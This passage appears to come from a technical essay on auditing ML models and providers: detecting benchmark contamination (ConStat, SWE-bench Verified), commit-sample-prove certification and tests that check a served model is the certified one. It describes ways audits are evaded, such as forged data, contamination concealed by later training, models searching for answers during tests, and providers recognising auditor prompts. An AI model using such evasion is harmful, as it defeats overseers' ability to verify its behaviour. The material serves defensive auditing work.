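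With 1,000 texts in each set, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in the average score gives a *t* of about 2.2, enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. A classifier that relied on this difference would have an AUC of only about 53%. Because the test averages over so many texts, it can detect very weak signs of training, but it is just as sensitive to a very weak mismatch between the two sets.

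Zhao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different topics of individual posts. They also took several passages from each post, which probably made the problem worse, because the t-test assumes that the texts are independent.

They warn that an author could exploit this weakness by deliberately supplying mismatched held-out texts to falsely accuse a provider. An auditor therefore can't simply trust the accuser's data and distrust the provider's.

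### Generating the held-out texts

Zhao and colleagues solve this by having a language model write the held-out texts. GPT-4's paraphrases of the originals worked badly. A classifier could distinguish them from the originals with an AUC of 99%, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". They did much better by fine-tuning a smaller model on part of the author's writing and having it complete other short passages from their beginnings. When they used the real endings as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set, the classifier's AUC fell to 52.2%.

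Even a small difference between real and generated endings can cause a false alarm, so the test includes a correction that compares two classifiers. One tries to distinguish the endings using only the text, and the other also uses the model's membership scores. If the provider did not train on the suspect texts, the scores should not help, so the null hypothesis is that the second classifier separates the endings no better than the first.

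For the blogger, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for unused posts. Zhao and colleagues then tested a used and an unused set from each of 16 parts of the Pile, and got the right answer in all 32 cases at the 5% level. But four of the 16 unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false alarms at the 10% level that Maini and colleagues used. Without the correction, the test was positive whether or not the model had been trained on the data.

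The mismatch problem also affects benchmarks. Many have separate training and test questions, and an auditor might use the test questions as the held-out set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that this caused significant false alarms on the benchmarks DROP and MMLU. It warns against judging leaderboard entries by dataset inference alone.

It is also difficult to find a comparison model that definitely wasn't trained on the benchmark. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) studied SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, using a model trained on the Pile. That model might already have been trained on SQuAD, so the researchers continued its training twice under identical conditions, once with benchmark questions and once without, and measured only the effect of the added exposure. They say that proving a model clean would require questions that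 provably weren't in its training data, such as questions written after that data was collected.

### Comparing scores on similar questions

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define a model as contaminated if it scores much better on a benchmark than its performance on similar questions would suggest, whatever the reason. Their test needs only the model's scores, so an auditor can apply it to any model that answers questions.

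The auditor first chooses a *reference benchmark*, which can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new questions in the same style, or another benchmark for the same skill. The reference may be easier or harder than the original, so the auditor also tests other models on both and fits a curve that converts a reference score into an expected score on the original. In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, so its expected score on the original is 37%. It scores 72%, which is 35 percentage points higher than expected.

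The null hypothesis is that the excess is no larger than a chosen amount, usually zero. The auditor calculates a p-value by repeating the analysis many times with randomly resampled questions and reference models, which shows how much the excess varies by chance.

Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated 61 models, 46 with the original questions and the rest with reworded ones. The test detected 98.4% of all 61 when it used new questions as the reference, and 89.1% of the 46 when it used reworded questions. The best competing methods detected 70.5% and 84.8%, respectively, even with the advantage of thresholds set using questions known to be clean. The test's estimates of how much contamination inflated the scores also closely matched the true amounts.

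They then examined 20 well-known models, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. The procedure flagged nine results, so fewer than one of them should be due to chance.

Mistral-7B, one of the flagged models, scored 39% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. This was about 8 points more than expected, with a p-value of 0.0015. Oren and colleagues had tested whether the same model had memorised the order of GSM8K's questions and got a p-value of 0.51. The two results are compatible because a model can do unusually well on a benchmark without having memorised its question order.

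A provider that trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best GSM8K score will tend to get an inflated score, even if the model never saw the benchmark questions. Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately count this as contamination. They suspect it helps explain why the top three models of their size on a public leaderboard with thousands of entries scored about 9 points too high on GSM8K. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a model, but an auditor who wants to accuse a provider of training on the test needs to know it, and this method can't determine it.

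A badly chosen reference can also mislead the auditor, much as mismatched held-out texts do, and the 5% error rate doesn't cover this because it only accounts for chance. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 36 points too high on GSM8K when the reference was another maths benchmark, MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format was responsible. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA makes it choose immediately between given answers, which puts a small model trained for reasoning at a disadvantage.

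The test can miss contamination if most of the reference models have also seen the benchmark. Their scores inflate the expected score, so the test measures only how much more contaminated the suspect model is than they are.

### Detection after reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used models trained to predict text. Providers now train many models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to problems. This further training is an important step in building *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it makes contamination much harder to detect.

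*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods. The researchers trained models on a random half of each benchmark's questions and kept the other half for comparison, so a mismatch between the halves can't explain the results. They report that subsequent reinforcement learning concealed the contamination.

A provider can also use benchmark questions in reinforcement learning. The model then gets rewards for its own answers instead of learning to reproduce a given text, so its loss on the benchmark may reveal little. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods did little better than guessing on such models. It proposes a method called Self-Critique that improves the AUC by up to 30%. Starting from 50%, the AUC of random guessing, that would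 mean up to 65%, or 80% if the figure refers to percentage points. Either would be useful for choosing which models to investigate, but neither is enough to accuse a provider on the basis of one question.

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found in *LaRA* that contamination changes how a model's internal representations respond to small changes in a question, and that this effect grows from layer to layer. Their method outperformed methods that use only the model's outputs. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor of a commercial model rarely has.

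*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* tested three leading approaches on models that had been through this kind of later training and found no "silver bullet". It concludes that statistical audits can't yet fully replace disclosing where the training data came from.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The programming benchmark SWE-bench shows how hard it can be to tell what went wrong with a score. Released in 2023, it uses real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Some of those tests were unfair, so software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, and OpenAI published the best 500 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024).

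In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI gave two reasons, faulty tests and contamination, and supported them with quite different kinds of evidence.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

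Faulty tests make scores too low by rejecting correct solutions, but they are not evidence that a model has seen the problems. The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because o3 found them difficult, and it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

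To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to elicit details of it from the model being tested. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much of the solution, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three tested models reproduced the official fix or exact wording for some problems.

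In one published example, Gemini was given little more than a problem's identification number and produced details of the problem description and the fix, including the exact line numbers. This is hard to explain unless it had seen them before. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the model received a hint that described much of the required change, though it also supplied a second condition that the hint did not mention.

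OpenAI did not publish the share of problems that each model recalled, so the examples prove that the models were exposed to some problems but not how many. The method also has no false alarm rate, unlike the statistical tests. OpenAI could have estimated one by asking the models the same questions about fixes made after their training data was collected.

The faulty tests unexpectedly provided a clue that GPT-5.2 might have been trained on the benchmark. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. A fair test would not have revealed that the model had learned this detail. But the model could have learned it from the project's public release notes, without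 ever seeing the benchmark.

OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. Contamination therefore probably raised scores, but OpenAI does not estimate by how much. An auditor could estimate the increase with ConStat, using a fair set of similar programming problems as the reference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

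### Private and refreshed benchmarks

Keeping questions from providers is simpler than detecting whether they have seen them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists regularly refreshed benchmarks as prevention, not detection. Organisers must constantly add recent questions so that a model can be tested on material that appeared after its training data was collected. This is a version of drawing the audit data after the model is fixed.

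A drop in score on the new questions doesn't prove that a model had seen the old ones, because the new ones may be harder. Researchers wrote GSM1k to imitate GSM8K as closely as possible, but Dekoninck and colleagues point out that small differences between the two might still explain part of the gap in models' scores. Their correction for difficulty would help here too.

Benchmark developers can also keep their questions private. OpenAI cites GDPVal, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. It says this approach is expensive but increasingly necessary. For benchmarks that have to be public, it recommends password protection and *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that let providers find the questions in their training data and remove them. Canary strings help only if the provider wants to avoid contamination.

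OpenAI switched to the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a similar programming benchmark, for the time being. When GPT-5 questioned models about this benchmark in the same way, it found some contamination, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Contamination may become more common because the questions are public.

Even new questions need protection during the evaluation. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes "search-time contamination", in which a model with internet access finds the benchmark's questions and answers online while being tested. The tests of training data would not detect this, because the model may never have trained on the questions. An auditor has to restrict the model's internet access or check which pages it opened.

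## Drawing the audit data after the model is fixed

An auditor doesn't have to recognise forged training data if they draw the audit data only after the provider can no longer change its model. Forging works because the provider can fit its training data to particular audit rows, which it can't do before the auditor draws them.

### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues call their version of this *commit-sample-prove*. It has three steps:

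1. The provider sends the auditor a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws *n* labelled rows at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model makes few enough errors on those rows.

The vulnerable sequence described at the start has the same ingredients, but with the first two steps swapped.

Once the model is fixed, its decision on every possible claim is fixed too, and so is the share of claims it gets wrong. Drawing the audit rows is then like drawing balls from a sealed urn. Even if the provider forged all of its training data or wrote the model's parameters by hand, a model with a high true error will still get many of the new rows wrong. The auditor therefore doesn't need to test the training data or ask about them.

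The audit works only if the provider cannot change models after it sees the rows. Practical commitments guarantee this only against a provider with limited computing power, because in principle several models could fit the same string. The security proof therefore involves a thought experiment in which the provider is run twice from the moment after it committed, with a different audit sample each time. Using two different models would break the commitment, which is infeasible, so the provider must use the same model both times. It must therefore have settled on that model before it saw either sample.

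### How many rows the auditor needs

A random sample can still be lucky or unlucky. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. For a model fixed in advance and *n* independent rows,

probability that the observed error differs from the true error by *d* or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2*nd*²)

Suppose the auditor wants to pass models with a true error of at most *t*. A model exactly at *t* would have an observed error above *t* about half the time, so the auditor adds a margin and passes every model with an observed error of at most *t* + *d*. The auditor can then make two kinds of mistake:

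- A model with a true error of at most *t* fails. Its observed error must be more than *d* too high.
- A model with a true error above *t* + 2*d* passes. Its observed error must be more than *d* too low.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each mistake to 2 × exp(−2*nd*²). A model whose true error exceeds *t* + 2*d* would therefore hardly ever pass. A model whose true error is between *t* and *t* + 2*d* may pass or fail.

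With 10,000 rows and a margin of 0.02, the limit is 2 × exp(−8), or about 0.0007. Halving the margin while keeping the same limit takes four times as many rows, so a margin of 0.01 requires 40,000.

If the auditor sets *t* at 5% and draws 10,000 rows, the insurer passes with up to 700 errors, but because of the gap of 2*d*, passing guarantees an accuracy of only 91%. To guarantee 95%, the auditor has to set *t* at 1% and allow no more than 300 errors. An insurer then needs a true accuracy of 99% to be confident of passing. With 40,000 rows, the auditor can guarantee 95% while allowing up to 1,600 errors, and an insurer needs a true accuracy of only 97% to be confident of passing.

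Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for any true error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Far fewer rows are enough for a model with few errors. By a normal approximation, an auditor can distinguish a true error rate of 5% from one of 9% using about 1,500 rows, with about a 0.1% chance of mistaking either for the other. Using fewer rows seems worthwhile, since labels are expensive and the proof usually takes more work as the number of rows grows.

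A small sample is enough to expose crude manipulation. A model that is right 30% of the time has less than one chance in 500 million of getting at least 19 of 20 new claims right. Large samples are needed to catch models that fall only a little short.

A pass is now good evidence that a model's true error is no higher than *t* + 2*d*. In the earlier example, Welch's test caught none of the 100 providers who had forged their training data. If their models all have true errors above *t* + 2*d*, an audit with an error probability of 0.0007 would pass fewer than 0.1 of them on average.

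### The fairness version

For the demographic parity gap, the auditor estimates two rates, and each can be off by *d*. The gap between them can then be off by 2*d*. Luck and colleagues therefore pass a model if its observed gap is at most *t* + 2*d*, and a pass bounds the true gap by *t* + 4*d*. The probability of each kind of mistake is at most

4 × exp(−2*md*²)

where *m* is the number of audit rows from the smaller group. The rest of the sample can't make up for a small *m*. If 10% of claimants belong to the smaller group, a sample of 10,000 contains about 1,000 of them, and with a margin of 0.02 the formula gives 1.8. A limit above 1 on a probability is no limit at all.

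Getting it down to 0.001 takes about 10,400 rows from the smaller group, which requires a random sample of about 104,000. The auditor can reduce this to about 20,800 rows in total by sampling the two groups separately, since the gap depends only on the rates within each group. These rows also take less work to prepare than those for an accuracy audit, because demographic parity compares only the model's decisions and nobody has to work out the correct ones.

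### Nine schemes and the order of their steps

Luck and colleagues checked nine certification schemes for exposure to forged data, and the main question was whether the provider has to commit before it sees the audit data. Six were at least partly exposed:

| Scheme | Property | Data that the proof covers | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree method by Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy | Not specified, may be public | If public |
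| zkCNN | Accuracy | Not specified, may be public | If public |
| ezDPS | Accuracy | Not specified, may be public | If public |
| Confidential-PROFITT | Group fairness | The provider's training data | Yes |
| P2NIA | Group fairness | Synthetic data made by the provider | Yes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Differential privacy | The provider's training data | Yes |
| Neural-network method by Kang and colleagues | Accuracy | A test set revealed after the commitment | No |
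| OATH | Group fairness | Calibration data and customers' queries | No |
| FairProof | Individual fairness | Each customer's own query | No |

The first three are easy to repair. The method by Zhang and colleagues can prove a decision tree's accuracy on any dataset, so it works unchanged as the third step of commit-sample-prove. The auditor only has to withhold the dataset until the provider has committed to the model.

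In the 2022 method by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model and the client commits to a test set before the client reveals that set, so neither can adjust its choice to the other's. Both also pay a deposit, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't or won't prove the accuracy it claimed. Without the deposit, a provider could look at the test set, see that it would fail, and walk away without a result. An auditor who takes no deposit should count a refusal as a failure.

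Drawing the data after the model is fixed would not be enough in Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA, because the provider also chooses the data. Confidential-PROFITT assumes that the training data are genuine. In P2NIA, the provider generates synthetic records from part of its training data and sends them to the auditor with the model's predictions. Nothing proves that the predictions came from the model, and even with such proof, the provider would still have chosen the records used to test the model.

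OATH, the scheme by Franzese and colleagues, checks fairness in two stages. The first uses a calibration dataset, and Luck and colleagues consider it vulnerable if the provider supplies the data. The second checks the decisions that real customers receive. Their queries arrive after the provider has fixed its model, much as in commit-sample-prove. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to their query, so the provider can't alter the record afterwards. The provider later proves, for some of these queries, that the certified model produced the answers and that the answers meet the fairness threshold.

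Franzese and colleagues prove that the number of queries that need verifying stays roughly constant, no matter how many the provider has answered. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on population size either. Customers wait 0.23 seconds for an answer, compared with almost four minutes under FairProof. The later audit takes under ten seconds per query on average, even for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

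Checking live decisions has drawbacks too. Some customers will have received unfair decisions before the audit finds the problem. OATH assumes that the provider doesn't collude with its customers, so it may not work against an insurer that submits convenient queries through friends. An accuracy audit of this kind would also need someone to establish the right decision for each query.

None of the nine schemes has a proof that its result holds for the wider population. Even the three that resist forging certify only the rows or queries they examined. Luck and colleagues suggest adding a sampling analysis like the one above.

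### What fresh data can't guarantee

The guarantee covers only the population that the auditor draws from. If the auditor waits for the commitment and then picks 10,000 claims at random from a public file of 50,000, a model that has memorised the file will still pass. If the auditor asks the insurer for recent claims, the insurer can choose which ones to hand over. The auditor needs a source that the provider neither knows in advance nor controls, such as customers themselves or a regulator with access to complete records.

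Labels are expensive. If a claims assessor needs 15 minutes per claim to determine the right decision, labeling 10,000 claims takes 2,500 hours. In the basic protocol, the auditor can use the labels only once, because the second step reveals them to the provider.

The population also changes. If it shifts by a total variation distance of 0.05 after the audit, the model's true error can rise by up to 5 percentage points, so a bound of 9% becomes 14%. A two-sample test comparing old and new claims can help the auditor decide when to repeat the audit, as long as both sets come from a trustworthy source.

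Finally, a low average error can hide errors on the rare kinds of claim described earlier, unless the auditor draws extra claims of those kinds.

### Reusing audit data

Luck and colleagues mention that an auditor could use secure multi-party computation to keep the audit rows hidden even during the audit. The auditor might then be able to reuse the rows, and how often would depend on what the provider learns from each audit.

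If the provider learns only whether each model passed, it learns very little from a failure, and it could have chosen the next model to submit before the audit began. Up to the first pass, 100 attempts are therefore equivalent to a list of 100 models chosen without any knowledge of the rows. If each bad model has a 0.07% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is at most 7%. Increasing the number of rows from 10,000 to about 15,300 lowers that limit to below 0.1%, and the auditor can use the same rows for all 100 attempts.

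Exact scores reveal much more, because a provider can make small changes to its model and see how the score changes. Over many rounds, the provider can fit the model to rows it has never seen. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues addressed this in 2015 with the *reusable holdout*, which they designed for researchers who test many ideas on the same data.

A researcher asks for a number, such as a model's accuracy. An algorithm calculates it on the researcher's training data and on the secret holdout data. If the two values are close, the algorithm returns the one from the training data, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout value with some noise added and counts the answer towards a limit. Once the limit is reached, the researcher needs new holdout data.

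The noise, which comes from differential privacy, limits how much any single holdout row can affect the answers, and this makes it hard to fit a later model to those rows. An honest provider whose models do equally well on both datasets could ask a great many questions. If the models did well only on the provider's own data, the provider would soon use up the budget, and each deduction would show the auditor that something was wrong.

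### Why privacy certificates remain an open problem

Fresh audit data can be used to test a model's accuracy and fairness because both depend on how it treats new cases. Differential privacy concerns how much the model can reveal about the people in its training data. The audit rows were not in the training data, so the model's decisions on them don't show whether it protects those people.

Confidential-DPproof therefore has the provider prove that it followed a private training procedure. The calculation of how much noise to add assumes each person has only one record, but a provider can break this assumption by copying records, as described earlier. Committing to the model first doesn't prevent this, because the training data must come from the provider.

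An auditor could attack the finished model, for example with membership inference, and measure how often the attack succeeds. Luck and colleagues point out that this often requires a lot of computation and relies on assumptions about the training data that are hard to check while the data stay secret. A failed attack wouldn't prove that the model protects privacy, because a better attack might succeed. The signed records discussed earlier could prevent copying, but they are still a proposal.

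### Checking that the provider still uses the same model

After certification, the provider might switch to another model. A proof that each answer came from the certified model would rule this out, but such proofs are still too slow for language models. The system by Kang and colleagues took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier, according to Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) in *Model Equality Testing*.

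Two-sample tests suit this problem because they check whether two distributions are equal, which is what the auditor wants to know. The auditor also generates both samples, one from the certified model and one from the service that customers use, so the provider cannot fit one to the other in advance.

Gao and colleagues developed their test to audit companies that offer access to public language models. Such a company might store the model's parameters at lower precision to save money, or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. Both change the distribution of answers, often without the customer's knowledge. The test uses maximum mean discrepancy with a kernel that counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

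With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. Its power was much lower when the only change was from full to 16-bit precision. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were about programming and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Many services return text instead of tokens, which makes the test less powerful. For Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the test compared characters and got these results:

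| What replaced the model | Detected |
|---|---|
| A model from another developer (OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini) | 100% |
| The same model at 4-bit precision | 100% |
| The older Llama-3 8B | 76% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model at 8-bit precision | 7% |

The last figure is barely above the false alarm rate, so a service could switch to 8-bit precision and usually pass.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for four Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published model at both full and 16-bit precision, since either precision seemed acceptable. Eleven of the 31 failed. One version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The services may have changed since then, and the test doesn't show what a company did or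 whether the answers got worse. On programming tasks, larger distances were moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy.

An auditor may care about one kind of behaviour and want to check it continually. Running an ordinary test every day would eventually produce a false alarm. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a test based on betting. The auditor sends each prompt to the certified model and the current one and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1, which each prompt multiplies by

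(1 + φ(certified model's score) − φ(current model's score)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how the two models' scores differ, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If ε is 0 and the behaviour hasn't changed, the two φ terms cancel out on average, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the auditor can check after every prompt and raise an alarm at 20 with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. If the behaviour has changed and the wealth typically grows by 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

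Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in stages and compared the results with the originals. For Llama3-8B, the test detected even the smallest of these changes almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed only hundreds of prompts to detect larger ones. Its false alarm rate was below 5%. In another experiment, it needed about 100 prompts to detect that a different model had taken over a translation task.

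The test can miss a model that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger, and Richter and colleagues say they didn't design it for such cases. It also requires a reliable way to score the behaviour, which doesn't yet exist for some behaviours, including deception. Both tests rely on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. A provider that can recognise the auditor's prompts can answer them with the certified model and everyone else's with another, so the auditor should send varied, realistic prompts from ordinary customer accounts.
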